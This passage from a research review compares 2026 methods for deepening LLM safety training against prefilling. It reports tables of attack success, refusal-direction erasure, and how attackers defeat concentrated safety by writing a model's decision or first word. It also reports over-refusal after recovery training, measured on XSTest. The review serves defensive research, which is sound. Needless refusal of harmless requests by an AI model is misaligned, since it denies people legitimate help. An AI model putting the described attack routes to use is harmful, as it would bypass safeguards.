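The experiments used versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusals other developers had removed. On average across the three models, prefilling with 20 tokens succeeded 45.3% of the time after standard preference training and 22.6% after the staged curriculum. A fixed easy-to-hard order with one reference model gave 40.8%. Three stages with a new reference each time, but random order within each stage, gave 34.9%. The gap between 40.8% and 34.9% is weak evidence that loosening the penalty helps when the training data includes whole harmful answers, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

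Kumar and colleagues also measured depth directly by calculating how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less probable after standard training and about 8,000 times less probable after the curriculum.

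Prefilling still succeeded between 15% and 29% of the time on the three models trained with the curriculum. A model can assign a very low probability to one harmful wording and still continue with another, so suppressing particular tokens doesn't ensure that the model recovers. The unsafe answers in this measurement also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, which probably makes the suppression look more general than it is.

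Bach and colleagues' method, targeted completion, instead penalises tokens that the base model favours. The prefilling attacks it resisted, described earlier, used openings of only four tokens.

### Training on values instead of refusals

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, trained models to take on the character of an honest and considerate person. A larger model played this person and answered questions from personality tests and a survey of social values. It then rewrote the questions as everyday situations and answered those too. Only 240 examples were refusals, also written in character, and each included a reason that fitted the person's values.

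They compared this with supervised training on the same amount of text, in which ordinary conversations replaced the character material and the refusals were generic. They then prefilled the answers with a single general phrase of agreement. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Starting model | No added training | Ordinary refusals | Safe role |
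|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B base | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| LRC-4B base | 24.7% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The method helped all four base models. It made one of the two existing assistants more vulnerable and hardly changed the other. A developer could therefore use it early in post-training, but the results give little reason to add it to a finished assistant.

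The test was also easy. Struppek and colleagues found that general phrases of agreement worked far less often than the best openings on recent models. Pang and colleagues show that a model can learn to recover from mild pressure without training on harmful openings, which is useful because such data is unpleasant to produce and tied to particular attacks. Their result does not show whether the learned character would hold after 40 tokens of detailed harmful text.

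### Backup refusals inside the model

Depth in this debate normally means position in the answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Erasing one direction in a model's activations can disable its refusals, so Coalson and Hong wanted the model to have backup ways to refuse.

Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, erases it and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for ten rounds, each time erasing a new direction along with the earlier ones. On harmless prompts, it erases nothing and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original assistant. After this training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 1% of plain harmful requests, even with all ten directions erased.

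Across five assistants with 2 to 14 billion parameters, six prompt-based attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. The average success rate of prefilling with 5 to 25 tokens fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate varied widely between models. It was at most 5.5% for both Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, while for Llama-3-8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%.

Llama-3-8B did best of the five against prompt attacks, at 0.5%. So a model can have several independent ways to refuse and still not use them once a harmful answer has begun. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may also need explicit training against prefilling.

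Recovery training can also leave a model's refusals dependent on a single internal signal. After Coalson and Hong trained Gemma-2-9B on recovery examples, an attack that reverses the word order of a request still succeeded 82% of the time, as it had before. The attack suppressed this signal, the model's refusal direction, by 96.4%, and restoring it brought the success rate to zero.

### Concentrating safety on purpose

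*ShallowDefend* takes nearly the opposite approach to these backups. It trains a model to commit to a safety decision before replying, and the reply itself changes little.

This design deliberately keeps the reply close to the base model, though that looks like a defect under the definition of shallow safety. If the decision is right and nobody can tamper with it, later tokens need less separate protection. Leaving them alone may also be the easiest way to preserve ability, because the model does its ordinary work there.

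The weakness is that the reply follows the decision even when someone else wrote the decision. GPT-OSS-120B was similarly vulnerable when attackers skipped its reasoning.

Concentrated safety therefore suits a hosted model whose developer controls the output format and doesn't let users write any of the output. It works poorly for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can write the decision themselves. Concentrating safety in the first word of a reply is worse still, because the model commits to a decision before writing any assessment, and a user may be able to supply that word.

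### Ability and needless refusals

The table gives the results of the five methods from 2026 that aim to make safety deeper or more redundant. The tests used different openings, judges and starting points, so the rates can be used to measure each method against its own comparison model, but not to rank the methods.

| Method | Comparison | Prefilling success | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged curriculum | Standard preference training, three models | 45.3% to 22.6% | General knowledge down 0.9 to 3.0 points; needless refusals near zero |
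| Harmful text anywhere | Ordinary refusals, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.3% to 21.2% | None reported |
| Targeted completion | Original assistant, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% to 0.2% | Eight of nine benchmarks within 1.2 points; toxic-language test down 4.7 |
| Fail-closed training | Original assistants, five models | 49.6% to 21.7% | General accuracy down 0.5 points; more needless refusals |
| Safe role | Ordinary refusals, four base models | 40.4% to 16.1% | General ability preserved and fewer needless refusals, according to Pang and colleagues |

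General ability fell little wherever researchers measured it. The clearest warning comes from Coalson and Hong, who tested recovery examples to compare them with their own method. They measured compliance on 50 prompts from XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, accuracy on six general benchmarks, and a conversation score out of 10. Each cell shows the result before and after recovery training.

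| Model | Mean success of six prompt attacks | XSTest prompts answered | General accuracy | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% to 2.2% | 72% to 30% | 58.5% to 57.0% | 6.0 to 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% to 2.2% | 98% to 26% | 61.2% to 59.1% | 6.4 to 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% to 2.6% | 98% to 40% | 61.2% to 45.5% | 6.8 to 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% to 39.6% | 100% to 100% | 67.5% to 51.4% | 6.8 to 6.8 |
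| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% to 9.0% | 94% to 98% | 68.4% to 64.2% | 7.0 to 4.8 |

These losses are far larger than the 2.3-point fall in win rate that Qi and colleagues reported for the same Llama-2 assistant. General instructions rarely look dangerous, so a developer who relied on a win rate measured on them would not have noticed that the model had stopped answering many harmless questions.

The table probably overstates how much ability must be lost to make safety deeper, though. Coalson and Hong used published versions of rival models where they could, and otherwise the original researchers' recommended settings. Qi and colleagues had chosen their recommended settings for Llama-2. Gemma-2-9B lost 16 points of accuracy and gained very little safety, which looks more like a poor training run than an unavoidable effect of deeper safety. Two of the five models showed no increase in needless refusals.

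The anchor seems to account for much of the difference. Coalson and Hong varied the weight of their KL penalty on harmless prompts while training Gemma-2-2B. With no penalty, the model complied with 40.8% of harmless requests, and four strong prompt attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. With the highest penalty, it complied with 94.5%, and the attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. General accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 60.0% without the penalty and 60.5% with it. Most of the needless refusals were therefore avoidable with a small loss of safety. The attacks did not include prefilling, so the experiment does not test whether a strong anchor makes safety shallower.

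The data used in the anchor also matters. Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest prompts in their harmless data, separate from the 50 they tested. This probably helped their method on that test, since the rival methods were not designed with this advantage. Even so, average compliance across the five models fell from 92.4% to 79.6%.

An anchor also preserves the original model's faults. Llama-2-7B already refused more than a quarter of the XSTest prompts, and holding it to its own answers would have reinforced those refusals. Coalson and Hong therefore dropped the KL penalty for this model and used Llama-3-8B's answers to the XSTest prompts.

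### Legitimate work with harmful text

A model may have good reasons to write harmful text and then continue its answer. It might translate a threat for a court, quote a false medical claim to correct it, or explain to a moderator why a message is abusive. Each answer contains words that would be a warning sign in another context.

Recovery examples don't teach this distinction. In the training data, harmful text in an answer always follows a harmful request and is always followed by a refusal. The anchor consists of everyday instructions, which rarely call for such text. A model could therefore satisfy both parts of the objective by learning to stop whenever its answer contains something harmful, whatever the user asked for.

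The standard tests would not reveal the problem, because XSTest measures whether a model accepts harmless requests and general benchmarks rarely require it to write anything harmful. The closest evidence is the 4.7-point drop that Bach and colleagues found on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test. A model that avoids tokens associated with harm may also become worse at judging them. But this result comes from one benchmark on one model, and classifying a statement differs from continuing a quotation.

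Refusal may not be the best way to recover. Young points out that stopping midway can be worse than finishing the answer and adding context. For example, if a model has begun to repeat a dangerous medical myth, an abrupt refusal would leave it uncorrected. Recovery data could include corrections, as well as harmless requests paired with answers that quote harmful text and then continue. None of the papers on the methods compared here reports testing whether models continue an answer when continuing is legitimate.

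### Measuring both sides in one model

Benchmark scores measure drift only indirectly, because a model's answers can change a great deal while its score stays the same. The case for staying close to the base model concerns the change in distribution. To test whether safety can be made deeper while the model stays close to its base, researchers need to measure divergence both along harmful answers and on ordinary prompts in the same model.

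Most of the studies did only half of this. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers and used a win rate to measure ability. Kumar and colleagues measured suppression along harmful answers and used benchmarks to measure ability. Coalson and Hong trained directly against divergence on harmless prompts but judged the result by benchmarks and attacks.

*SAVeR²* comes closest to combining deeper safety with retained ability, since its models diverged from the base model at later tokens on safety data but stayed close to it on general data. *HARC*'s results suggest the same combination in behaviour. Neither paper varied the depth of safety while holding ordinary drift fixed, so they cannot show the size of any trade-off between the two.

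An experiment could settle this by training many copies of one assistant, independently varying the depth of the recovery training and the strength of the anchor on harmless prompts. The recovery training would range from ordinary refusals alone to refusals after 500 tokens of harmful text. Another set of copies would have the same anchor with added examples of legitimate work with harmful text.

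For each copy, the researchers would measure:

- the chance of recovery after 5, 40, 100 and 500 harmful tokens, using answers from models that played no part in the training
- divergence from the original assistant on ordinary prompts and along harmful answers
- general ability, needless refusals and success at legitimate tasks that involve harmful text

Researchers would compare copies of the model that refuse plain harmful requests equally often, and judge the full content of the answers rather than only look for refusal phrases.

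The forgetting law predicts that deeper copies will lose more ability even with a strong anchor, because it counts all drift on the task the model has just learned. If ability depends instead on drift on ordinary prompts, copies that drift equally little on those prompts should keep the same ability at every depth. If ability drops only in legitimate work with harmful text, and drops less when the training includes such work, that would suggest the training data had too little of it. If the loss remains however much of that data the researchers add, deeper safety does reduce ability, at least for a model of that size.
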